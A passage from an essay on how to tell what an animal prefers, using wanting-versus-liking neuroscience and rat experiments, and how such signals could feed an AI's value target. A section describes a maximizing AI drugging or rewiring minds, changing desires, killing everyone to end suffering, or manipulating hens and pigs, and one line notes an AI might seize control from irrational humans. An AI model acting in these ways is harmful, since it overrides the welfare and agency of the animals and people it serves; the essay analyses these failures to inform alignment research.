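This is hard to settle even when the individual can talk. *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) discusses B-19, a young man in the 1960s who pressed a button to stimulate his own brain through implanted electrodes and protested when the researchers took it away. Berridge and Aldridge think the current made him "want" to press the button again without giving him intense pleasure. The published accounts never quote him calling the sensation pleasant, and although it aroused him sexually, it did not lead to orgasm. However, his doctors listed "feelings of pleasure" among its effects, so the case is less clear than Berridge and Aldridge suggest.

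The other patient, a woman, sometimes stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. The stimulation gave her erotic feelings, but also extreme thirst and underlying anxiety. She evidently felt a powerful urge to continue. If felt attraction were all that mattered, her doctors would have had a strong reason to leave her the button, and her neglect of everything else would matter only insofar as it frustrated other desires. But most people would want to know whether she enjoyed the stimulation before deciding if she should keep the button.

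### Does an unfelt want count?

Choice and felt attraction lead to different conclusions about the cocaine users in Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin's 1992 study, who kept choosing a drug they couldn't detect. Anselme and Robinson report that the doses ranged from 4 to 50 milligrams. At moderate and high doses, the users consistently chose cocaine over salt water and could feel its effects. They also kept choosing the 4-milligram dose, even though they mistook it for salt water and felt no more effect than salt water gave them. The researchers recorded no cardiovascular response at that dose.

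Robinson and Berridge describe a similar result with morphine. People who used opioids worked for a very low dose that they said was a placebo, but would not work for an actual placebo.

Suppose the researchers had secretly replaced the 4-milligram dose with salt water. By their own account, the users would have had nothing to miss, since they already thought they were getting salt water. If choice is what counts, they would still have lost something they preferred, yet it is hard to see how the change would have made them worse off. This suggests that satisfying an unfelt want has little or no value in itself.

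An unfelt want may still be useful evidence. It might reflect a need the individual hasn't noticed, or a feeling too faint to report. The cocaine users may have felt something slight that they couldn't put into words. The finding also depends on the users' own reports, and Berridge has warned that people often misdescribe their reactions.

Animals can't report their wants, even unreliably, so nobody can sort those wants into felt and unfelt. Ignoring every want that might be unfelt would leave animals with no preferences, and the same standard would rule out their liking reactions. It is more reasonable to judge how likely each want is to be felt. People generally notice their strong cravings, while the cocaine users didn't notice their mild bias toward one of two buttons. If animals are similar, an animal that works long and hard for something is more likely to feel the want than one that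 slightly favors a particular lever.

### Goal value

Cues can make an animal's "wanting" rise and fall within seconds, but the value it places on a goal is steadier. In Cindy Wyvell's experiments, extra dopamine from amphetamine quadrupled rats' bursts of lever pressing during a sugar cue but didn't change their steady pressing between cues. Berridge and Aldridge treat the steady pressing as ordinary wanting, based on how good the rats expected the sugar to be. Rats sensitized to amphetamine had similarly large bursts, even after ten days without the drug.

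There is good reason to measure these rats' preference for sugar by their steady pressing, because the sugar did not get any better when the cue came on. But steady pressing can also be a habit, so it would need a devaluation test before anyone could treat it as a measure of goal value.

Goal value's main weakness is that it depends on past experience. A rat newly short of salt won't work for salty water that it remembers as disgusting, even though it needs the salt and would like the taste now. An animal also has no goal value for things it has never tried.

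Letting the animal try the thing first, while in its present state, is a good solution when trying it is quick and safe. But the animal never experiences some benefits as outcomes. For example, a cow can't learn from experience that a vaccine kept her well.

It is also unclear why goal value should matter. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting almost constant cravings because cigarettes cause cancer. He does what he thinks best at every moment, but he is miserable. If he then died of an unrelated brain aneurysm, his restraint would have gained him nothing. Heathwood concludes that doing what one calmly judges best isn't itself a benefit. This is less of a worry for rats, because their goal values come from what they have enjoyed. But then the enjoyment may be what matters, with goal value as a guide to it.

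### Liking

Liking has the most direct connection to how life feels to the animal, if the animal feels the liking. It also doesn't depend on the animal's ability to act. The rats that had lost their dopamine chose nothing and would have starved, but they still reacted to sugar as other rats do. Someone who relied on their choices would have no reason to give them sugar or any other food.

The hardest objection is that something can be pleasant now and bad for the animal later. Rich food is one example. Another would be a drug that acts on a hedonic hotspot, which could make sugar more pleasant to a rat without otherwise benefiting it. Animals may also care about things other than pleasure. Capuchins sometimes take a food they like less, perhaps to keep some control over what happens to them.

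A defender can reply that all the pleasant and unpleasant moments in the animal's life should count. If rich food gives a dog ten good minutes a day but eventually makes walking painful, the pain belongs in the total.

This is a sensible reply, but it requires more than a measure of liking. Read's *Back to Kahneman* starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that using momentary pleasure to evaluate something that lasts requires a separate value judgment. Read proposes two conditions. The measurement must capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and the episode must be fully independent of others that might be combined with it. No measure of liking in animals comes close to meeting the first condition, since the best one covers only taste. A dog's dinner doesn't meet the second, because the harm comes from having too many dinners.

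An animal's total liking over its lifetime is also less like a preference than its liking at a given moment. A dog can like its dinner, but it presumably has no attitude toward its total pleasure over ten years. Someone who restricts the dog's food to increase that total is acting on a theory of welfare rather than on the dog's preference, and should be able to defend that theory.

### Keeping several signals apart

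It may not be necessary to choose one signal. Berridge and Aldridge use a scheme from Kahneman and colleagues that divides the value of a reward into four kinds of utility:

- Decision utility is the value that shows in what an individual actually chooses and pursues.
- Predicted utility is how much the individual expects to like the outcome.
- Experienced utility is how much the individual likes it on getting it.
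- Remembered utility is how good the individual remembers it being.

Experienced utility corresponds to liking. Goal value is close to predicted utility, which usually depends on remembered utility. Incentive salience is one component of decision utility, and a cue can raise it while the other kinds of utility stay the same.

The scheme helps show what has gone wrong with a choice. If someone orders a dish expecting to enjoy it but doesn't, their prediction was wrong. Berridge and Aldridge call such a choice mistaken but rational. They reserve "irrational" for choosing something out of proportion to how much one expects to like it, so that decision utility exceeds predicted utility. An example would be a person who relapses while fully expecting not to enjoy the drug.

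By this definition, the rat at the rod is probably irrational. It has felt the shock several times, and it sometimes holds back a paw as if expecting another. But the salt-deprived rat may be irrational too. It has only bad memories of the salt water, so if its expectation comes from those memories, it is pursuing something it expects to dislike, yet it likes the salt when it gets it. Perhaps the rat's brain had already updated its prediction, since many of the rats made liking reactions before tasting the salt. Either way, the fact that an animal pursues something it remembers disliking isn't enough to show that the pursuit is bad for it. The scheme shows when the signals disagree but not which one to follow.

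### Setting some choices aside

Another approach keeps choice as the standard but ignores choices that an animal or person makes when something has gone wrong in the brain. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) developed it for people with addictions in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*. They assume that people with an addiction often use the drug by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they know this and try to manage it.

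In Bernheim and Rangel's account, the brain has a fast, automatic system that learns to forecast how pleasant something will be. Addictive drugs release dopamine directly, which disrupts the learning, so the system comes to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. A person can sometimes override the forecast by thinking about the consequences, but can't correct it, and a stronger forecast is harder to override. An early version of the work, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), makes clear that a drug cue changes how the brain represents the decision, not what the person prefers.

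Only some drug use is therefore a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel would infer what people prefer from choices made when the system is working properly. They can also point to people with addictions who check themselves into locked clinics so that they can't use the drug later, and to others who call their drug use a mistake while they are still using.

Berridge and Aldridge don't think extra dopamine made Wyvell's rats expect more pleasure, because the drug was present throughout the session and the extra pressing occurred only during the cue. In their view, the cue made the rats want the reward more without making them expect to enjoy it more. For someone deciding whether to trust a choice, both accounts imply much the same thing, that the strength of the pursuit overstates how much the individual would enjoy the reward.

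### What marks a malfunction?

Bernheim and Rangel insist on a high standard of evidence for calling a choice a malfunction, because otherwise it would be easy to apply the label to any choice we disapproved of. They also point out that choices alone can never show that a choice was mistaken, since one can always say that the person's tastes were different at that moment. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the brain. Even then, prejudice can still influence the judgment, as it did when psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder.

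Their own test for addictive drugs is whether the brain's forecast exceeds the pleasure that follows. The test assumes that choices are supposed to lead to pleasure. Someone who thinks liking is the animal's real preference will accept that assumption, but the test can't help decide between liking and the other candidates.

An artificial cause isn't a good test either. Researchers used injections to make rats short of salt, but the rats' new interest in salt was a normal response to that shortage. The rarity of the state doesn't help either. Bernheim and Rangel show that weighting preferences by how often they occur gives nearly all the weight to calm ones if a person is in a "hot" state only for moments and calm the rest of the time. With that weighting, one day of salt hunger would count for almost nothing against a lifetime of finding strong salt disgusting. They could answer that a salt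 shortage changes the rat's tastes rather than causing a lapse. That seems right, but then we need a way to tell a change of taste from a lapse.

A more promising test is whether the animal's pursuit still responds to the things that normally change it. The London pedestrian failed to notice visible traffic, and we can recognize that failure without a theory of well-being. The laser seems to have stopped the rod's shock from deterring the rats, since a shock did deter the control rats, and most of the stimulated rats once the laser was off. The salt-deprived rats, by contrast, became more attracted to the lever when their bodies needed salt, and less attracted once the need had passed.

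This test assumes that an animal's normal responses deserve more trust than its disrupted ones, which is a reasonable starting point and doesn't require assuming that pleasure is the goal. The test gives a reason to doubt the rat's choice at the rod, but it doesn't show what the rat prefers instead. It also wouldn't detect a problem when every system is working as it evolved to but the animal's surroundings have changed, which may well be the overweight dog's situation.

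Some theorists doubt that anything has malfunctioned. Ainslie (2017) describes impulsiveness as switching from a better, later option to a poorer, earlier one as both come closer, and argues that explanations such as incentive salience have been stretched beyond what laboratory work supports. If the pull of a quick reward explains a relapse, the person preferred the drug at that moment and had a different preference the day before. This may describe many human temptations, but it fits the rod poorly, since the shock came at once and most of the rats would not work for the laser alone.

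### Four animals

The table applies the four candidates to four animals. The dog is a hypothetical case, and its entries are what most owners would expect.

| Animal | Choice | Felt attraction | Goal value | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat at the electrified rod, laser on | The rod | The rod, if the rat feels the pull; its aversion to the shock counts against | Probably to stay away, but untested | Probably to stay away; no direct measure |
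| Dopamine-depleted rat beside food | Not to eat | No sign of any; its feelings are unknown | Unknown | Sweet food |
| Salt-deprived rat that hasn't yet tasted salt in this state | To approach the salt cue | The salt cue, if the rat feels the pull | To avoid strong salt | Strong salt, once it arrives |
| Overweight dog offered rich food | The food | The food | The food, if it has enjoyed it before | The food |

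The most useful cases for comparing the candidate signals are two in which the rat's needs are clear. The dopamine-depleted rat needs food and enjoys sweetness but does nothing to get it, so liking is the better guide. We don't know whether it feels a desire that it can't act on, and its failure to eat doesn't prove that it feels none. The salt-deprived rat needs salt and will enjoy it. For this rat, the pull of a cue is a better guide than goal value, because the pull changes before the rat has had a chance to learn. An AI that always discounted "wanting" would therefore misjudge this rat's preference.

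The rat chooses to touch the rod and may well feel attracted to it, but the best guess is that it doesn't like the experience. The strongest case for keeping the rat away from the rod rests on two different kinds of evidence. The shocks probably hurt, and the laser kept them from having their normal effect on the rat's behavior. Neither point depends on knowing how the attraction felt.

So no candidate gives a sensible answer for every animal. One response is to give up on finding a single preference. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, an essay on a rationality forum, observes that people may crave popcorn in a movie theater and have no interest in it at a car dealership. It concludes that when different influences pull behavior in different directions, trying to extract "preferences" oversimplifies the situation. This may be correct as a description of the rat, but a commenter replied that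 the future can only turn out one way, so we still have to choose which way. For the rat, that means deciding whether to leave the rod in the cage or take it out.

An AI can use different signals in different situations to judge what an animal prefers. Choice is a good default when the animal has experience and real alternatives and shows no sign of disruption. Liking matters most when the animal can't act, or when what happens to the animal no longer changes what it pursues. Goal value is most useful when the animal has recently tried the thing. A sudden new attraction is a reason to check whether the animal's needs have changed.

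The dog's case is different because all four candidates favor the food. Better evidence about its preferences would probably only confirm that it wants and enjoys the food. An owner who puts the bowl away does so because the extra weight may harm the dog later, which the dog doesn't know. The owner may be right to refuse, but the reason is the dog's welfare, not a preference it has now.

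## Using these signals in an AI's value target

The owner who puts the dog's bowl away relies on a view about what is good for dogs. The builders of an AI that looks after animals would have to decide whether its value target should include such a view or only what the animals themselves want.

### Extrapolating the volition of every sentient being

Moret would start from what animals want. The proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, applies Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition to all sentient beings. Moret compares extrapolating only humans' wishes to extrapolating only men's, or only those of the head of the company that builds the AI. The AI might still treat those left out well, but only as far as the people included cared about them. Moret expects humans to care less about animals than about one another, and cites factory farming as evidence.

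The AI would build a detailed model of each animal's mind, give the model more knowledge and more time to think, and act on the preferences that the improved models shared. It would not have to alter any animal's brain. Moret accepts that nobody knows what an improved squirrel would want, but thinks that if the process is possible for humans, it is probably possible for many animals too, because their minds are simpler than ours.

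Moret assumes that every sentient being wants, at the very least, to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. This favors liking, because how experiences feel is then the one thing every animal is sure to care about. But many animals may also have richer goals, which Moret would count too, and a rat's attraction to the electrified rod could be one of them. The paper does not discuss cases in which wanting and liking differ, and it has no rule for a rat that is drawn to the rod and hurt by it.

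Even the minimal assumption is questionable. An animal that enjoys sugar may want the sugar without having any desire about its own experiences, much as a small child may want to go on the swing without thinking about how swinging feels.

One worry about including animals is that predators want to hunt. Moret replies that the AI would count the prey's desires as well, and assumes that the wish to be free from unbearable suffering is probably the strongest desire a sentient being can have. This is plausible for extreme suffering, but the rats kept returning to a rod that probably hurt them, so the AI could not rely on an animal's behavior to judge how strongly the animal wants its pain to stop.

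A critic can also object that it makes no sense to ask for a dog's coherent extrapolated volition, because a dog has no views about how its wishes should be extrapolated. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI should extrapolate our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". People can have views about this. Someone might, for example, be glad for an AI to correct their factual mistakes but not want it to reason them out of their religion.

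Moret answers that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that the improvements would give animals' models the abilities that the animals lack. An improved model of a dog might well have views about how to extrapolate dogs' volitions. But the builders would have to choose the improvements before the model could have any views, and different improvements might lead to different views. Humans have a version of this problem, though they can at least object before the process begins.

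Perhaps the builders could drop the condition for animals. A roundworm's goals hardly change over its life, so extrapolating them might add nothing. Dropping the condition is less helpful for a rat whose present goals conflict.

### What would the rat at the rod want if it knew more?

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the rod experiment and looked for the amygdala cells responsible. Activating only the cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor was enough to attract rats to the rod. These rats took about 14 shocks a day for three days, while control rats took fewer than two. On the fourth day the researchers turned the laser off but left the electricity on, and the rats took only about two shocks. On the fifth day the laser was on again, and they took between 11 and 12.

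By the end of the third day, the average stimulated rat had received more than 40 shocks, so adding more information about the rod to a model of this rat would change little. The model's builders could also add information about the laser, but knowing the cause of a craving doesn't necessarily remove it. Many smokers, for example, know that nicotine causes their craving and still have it. What the modeled rat wants will depend on whether the builders keep, weaken or delete its attraction to the rod.

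If the builders keep this desire, the AI leaves the rod in the cage and might even clear obstacles out of the way, because the modeled rat understands the shocks perfectly and still wants to reach the rod. A defender could say that builders who remove a desire because they disapprove of it have replaced the animal's wishes with their own. But the AI would then be arranging for an animal to receive dozens of painful shocks and calling this what the animal wants. Offering a rod with no current might not satisfy the rat, because the rats that Warlow and colleagues tested took no special interest in a rod that had never been electrified.

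The builders could instead weaken the attraction, on the grounds that cravings tend to fade when people have time to think. Suppose the rat's attraction to the rod has a strength of 10 and its aversion to the shock a strength of 4. If the builders halve the attraction to 5, the modeled rat still goes back. If they cut it to 3, the rat stays away. The result therefore depends on the number the builders choose. Nobody knows how much a rat's craving would fade on reflection, since rats don't reflect in this way. The real rats touched the rod often with the laser on and rarely with it off, but that doesn't help the builders choose between 5 and 3.

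If they delete the attraction, the model behaves as if the laser were off. It avoids the rod, as the real rats mostly did on the fourth day, and the AI takes the rod away. This seems the best answer for this rat, because the laser stops the shocks from having their normal effect. But it is hard to state a rule that the AI could apply to other animals. If it deleted every attraction that depends on dopamine, it would also remove the salt-deprived rat's attraction to a cue for salt, and its models would pursue nothing, like the dopamine-depleted rats.

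A rule that deleted only artificial attractions would not help an animal whose compulsion came from stress or an unpredictable feeder. It is also harder to find out how such an animal would behave without the compulsion, because there is no laser for researchers to switch off.

Moret's minimal assumption might settle the rat's case if the wish to be free from pain outweighed the attraction to the rod. But the argument for removing the rod from the cage would then rest mostly on that assumption, and the extrapolation would add very little.

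### Two explanations for the same lever presses

Before an AI could extrapolate an animal's preferences, it would have to find out what they are now. The usual method for learning preferences from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved mathematically that this method has a basic limit, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

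They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, R, says how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behavior, including any mistakes. The resulting behavior is called a policy, π:

p(R) = π

An observer can see an animal's behavior, but not its reward function (what it values) or its planner (how it turns those values into behavior). Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the agent values. So a rat that presses a lever for food might value the food and be good at getting it, might value nothing and press regardless, or might hate the food and always do the opposite of what it wants.

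More observation of behavior can't make one of these rival explanations more likely than another, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about the result, calls such explanations "prediction-identical" because they predict the same behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't rule out absurd explanations by choosing the simplest one, even though most people would reject the rat that hates its food as needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. An explanation in which the agent values nothing needs little more than a description of the behavior, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible explanation also stays about the same length if all the values are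 reversed and the planner seeks whatever the agent values least. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones.

The mistake could be serious. If an AI makes no assumptions about how an agent errs, the loss by the agent's values might be at least half the largest possible loss, whatever the AI does.

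Suppose a rat has two levers. One has a light above it and delivers a banana drink, and the other has no light and delivers an apple drink. In an hour, the rat presses the banana lever 30 times and the apple lever 10 times. Assume the number of presses is 10 times the value of the drink, multiplied by the pull of any light.

| Explanation | Value of banana | Value of apple | Pull of the light | Banana presses | Apple presses |
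|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rat prefers banana | 3 | 1 | 1 (no effect) | 10 × 3 × 1 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| The light distorts its choice | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 10 × 0.5 × 6 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

Both explanations fit the presses exactly, but in one the rat values banana three times as much as apple, and in the other it values apple twice as much as banana. An AI built to stock the cage with the rat's favorite drink couldn't tell from the presses which one to choose.

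Someone could move the light to the apple lever. If the rat prefers banana, it should still press 30 times for banana and 10 for apple. If the light distorts its choice, it should press 5 times for banana and 60 for apple. A result close to 5 and 60 would count against the first explanation, but someone could still defend it by saying that the rat really values a drink more when there is a light above the lever.

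A taste reactivity test would add a different kind of evidence, since it needs no lever or light. If the rat showed more liking for apple, that would favor the explanation that the light distorts its choice. This conclusion assumes that liking reactions are a sign of what the rat values. Someone who thinks an animal's real preference is what attracts it could accept the taste results and still say the rat prefers banana.

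Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. People must share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational, even though behavior alone can't show this.

The paper also suggests looking inside the agent. If Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob, she may want to win the money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that she will. She would make the same move either way, but someone who could follow her reasoning and knew what each step stood for could tell which it was. Recordings of a rat's dopamine and counts of its liking reactions offer a similar but partial view inside the animal, and their usefulness depends on the decades of experiments that link them to pursuit and pleasure.

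The rats at the rod are a real example of this problem. They may keep touching the rod because they value the laser stimulation itself and put up with the shocks to get it, or because the laser makes the rod attractive without being something they value. To tell these apart, Nguyen and Berridge let rats turn on the laser with no rod present. Only about 60 percent did. The rest had taken slightly fewer shocks at the rod than the rats that did, about 14 a day compared with 17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

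The first explanation looks unlikely for the rats that ignored the laser, but there were only 11 of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The explanation could still partly apply to the other rats. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* also reports that rats licked an empty bottle to receive stimulation of the central amygdala, so in some experiments rats clearly will work for the stimulation.

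An AI will usually have much more data on what animals do than on what they like. *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (2021) describes a neural network that estimates incentive salience from large records of behavior. It omits liking because liking is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Liking would also be hard to measure from barn video, even with software that reads animals' faces, so an AI trained on such video might have a good model of what attracts pigs but a poor one of what they enjoy.

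### What happens when an AI maximizes a signal

Finding the right signal would not be enough if the AI then tried to maximize it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an extremely powerful AI that pursues its goals literally. They draw on Berridge's work, in which pleasure is a "gloss" that hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. An AI told to maximize human pleasure could use drugs or brain surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people sense. Or it might find it easier to alter people's brains to give them intense pleasure from a single experience, such as lying still on the ground.

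Maximizing the satisfaction of desires could have much the same result. People's desires are inconsistent and conflict with those of others, so the AI might satisfy more of them by changing the desires than by changing the world. For example, it could make people want only to lie on the ground, which is easy to satisfy. An AI whose goal was to minimize suffering could painlessly kill everyone.

Muehlhauser and Helm are writing about humans, but an AI could do the same to pigs, which would be less able to object. They conclude that people value more than pleasure, since most people recoil from a world that contains nothing else. That reaction is weaker evidence about pigs. Someone who believes that a pig's welfare consists entirely of pleasure could accept a barn full of blissful, motionless pigs, but someone who thinks that pigs also benefit from exploring, choosing and having healthy bodies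 would not.

Another reason not to maximize liking is that doing so may not provide long-run benefits. The *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) describes a theory in which liking evaluates things and wanting adjusts behavior to match. Liking is often tied to immediate sensations, in this theory, while wanting comes to reflect the long-run consequences of choices. The report also describes Peter Dayan's related idea that liking is a quick first estimate of how good something will be in the long run. If Dayan is right, an AI that maximized liking would inflate the estimate without necessarily providing the long-run benefit.

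An AI might manipulate an animal even if it were almost certain that this was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show how, and made-up numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose an AI can give some hens ordinary care worth 10 units to them. It could also give them a drug that makes them crave a flashing light, which costs almost nothing to supply. The AI thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that this new craving counts as something the hens really value. If it does count, satisfying it is worth 500 units. If it doesn't, the hens still get 8 units, because watching the light hardly interferes with their care. The expected value of giving the drug is then:

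0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.92

This is more than 10, so an AI that maximizes expected value gives the hens the drug. Making the AI more accurate about hens would help only if it became certain enough to ignore the small chance of a very large value.

A system that manages a barn could change the signals it measures without rewiring a pig's brain, which no such system can do today. If it scored a feeder by how much time pigs spent there, it might learn to make the feeder unreliable, since uncertain rewards can make cues more attractive. If it scored meals by how eagerly animals anticipated them, it could raise the score by feeding the animals less often. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish an AI that respects their agency from one that gets their approval by changing what they want.

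Moret anticipates one version of this. If the AI had to satisfy whatever beings would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily fulfilled wishes. Moret would therefore have the AI act on the volitions of the beings that exist at the time, and consider new beings only once they exist. This is a good safeguard against creating such minds. It should also discourage the AI from changing what an existing pig wants, unless the pig's extrapolated volition favored the change. But this depends on the AI having extrapolated the pig's volition correctly.

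Muehlhauser and Helm similarly recommend that the AI use people's ideal preferences rather than their present ones. For the rat, this again raises the question of whether its ideal preferences include the rod.

### Rules for conflicting signals

Builders who don't want an AI to maximize one signal could have it treat all the signals as evidence about welfare, act only when the signals agree, or act cautiously whenever they conflict.

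*AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) comes closest to proposing that an AI treat signals as evidence of welfare. In the article's proposal, the AI would receive all the available data on animals' behavior and bodies, such as movements and temperatures from implanted microchips, camera-trap footage, and measures of stress. Eventually it would also receive recordings of brain activity. It would get the raw data instead of people's conclusions, because people who want meat, milk or land may interpret the data in their own favor. The article also distinguishes the preferences an animal's behavior reveals from the animal's interests.

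This approach lets the AI use facts that no preference signal contains, such as the dog's weight, but somebody has to define welfare. Raw data might show that hens with perches are less stressed, but not how much a calm life matters compared with a free one. A confident AI might also overrule animals constantly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI serving the preferences of an irrational human would have a reason to take control from that person, and most animals would seem irrational to such an AI at least some of the time.

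A rule that the AI act only when the signals agree would be harder to exploit. An AI that made a feeder more attractive without making the food more pleasant would gain nothing, because it would raise only one of the signals. Nobody seems to have proposed this rule for the signals within a single animal. The closest proposal is Yudkowsky's condition that the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which Moret extends to agreement among all sentient beings. An AI that required agreement would often do nothing, and some of the animals it failed to help would be those in greatest need. It would also do harm whenever the signals all pointed to something harmful.

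Caution means choosing actions that the AI can undo, avoiding the worst outcomes, and collecting more evidence before doing anything permanent. Armstrong and Mindermann offer some support for this, though they don't apply their argument to animals. They say it can be desirable to stay close to agnostic about someone's values, because an AI with a mistaken model can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. Moret is cautious about which beings to include, and would count any with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, but that doesn't determine which of a being's signals to trust. Caution takes time, which a starving animal may not have. It can also lead the AI to leave things as they are, even when an animal's present conditions are bad.

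The table applies each rule to the four animals from the previous section. Each entry is a judgment about what an AI following that rule would probably do.

| Animal | Signals as evidence of welfare | Agreement required | Caution when signals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat at the electrified rod | Remove the rod | No decision, so the rod stays | Remove the rod for now and test the rat with the laser off |
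| Dopamine-depleted rat beside food | Feed it | No decision, so it starves | Feed it, because death is permanent |
| Salt-deprived rat that hasn't yet tasted salt in this state | Give it salt | Wait until it has tasted salt | Offer a little salt and watch its reaction |
| Overweight dog offered rich food | Limit the food | Give it the food | Give it the food, because the signals don't conflict |

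Using signals as evidence of welfare gives the most sensible results here, but these cases are easy because we already know what each animal needs. With an unfamiliar species, the AI could be badly wrong about welfare and have no reason to doubt its estimate. Combining the rules would be safer. The AI could use all the signals to estimate what is good for an animal, act cautiously when they conflict, and apply the agreement rule only to changes that would be hard to reverse, such as breeding animals to want different things. The builders would still have to decide how bad each possible mistake would be, because the signals don't measure that.

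### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on animals and AI has mostly been about getting AI systems to consider animals at all. Tse, Moret, Ziesche and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that people should prevent harm to animals when this takes little sacrifice, and that AI systems should therefore have at least a basic concern for animal welfare. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, they say they had practical reasons for asking only for "basic" concern, and they agree that some uses of AI call for more.

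Other researchers have begun to train this concern into language models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes doing this partway through a model's training. The effect was stronger when the training linked compassion to the AI's usual persona, and the researchers found no harm to the model's other abilities. They also released ANIMA, a public test of how compassionately a model reasons about animal welfare.

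The effect may not survive later training. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a model to be helpful preserves such values much less well than training it to write code. This is partly because the guidelines for people who rate a model's answers don't cover compassion for animals, and users seldom ask for it. Even a more compassionate model wouldn't know from compassion alone what to do about the rat. A compassionate person could want to take the rod away because it hurts the rat, or leave it because the rat keeps going back.

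*Positive Alignment* (2026) is more specific about what to measure. It calls for structured frameworks that assess animals' physical and mental well-being, and cites work by the animal welfare scientist David Mellor. An earlier framework by Mellor and Reid covers hunger and thirst, the environment, disease and injury, restrictions on behavior, and distress such as fear and pain. An AI could use a list like this to decide what to look at, but the list includes no rule for cases where a pig's behavior suggests one thing and its pleasure reactions another.

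In a post published by Anima International, an animal advocacy group, the author considers how specific an AI's value target should be, from broad principles such as compassion and fairness to particular outcomes such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. The author is about 85 percent confident in telling an AI to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and worries that autonomy or something else might matter more. This target is closer to liking than to wanting, but the author doesn't say which behavior or brain activity an AI should use to measure happiness. The post also mentions that a future AI could offer us animals engineered to enjoy life on factory farms, which would satisfy a target based only on pleasure.

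None of these proposals seems to specify whether an AI should use an animal's choices, attractions, goal values or liking reactions. They may not need to while AI systems mainly give advice or do people's shopping, but the training examples can still determine which signals an AI relies on. Anima International suggests, for example, training an AI that buys a company's supplies to choose eggs from farms with higher welfare, even at a somewhat higher price. The AI would learn to rely on whatever combination of choices, health and stress the description "higher welfare" was based on, and its builders might never have considered whether the hens enjoyed what those farms provided.
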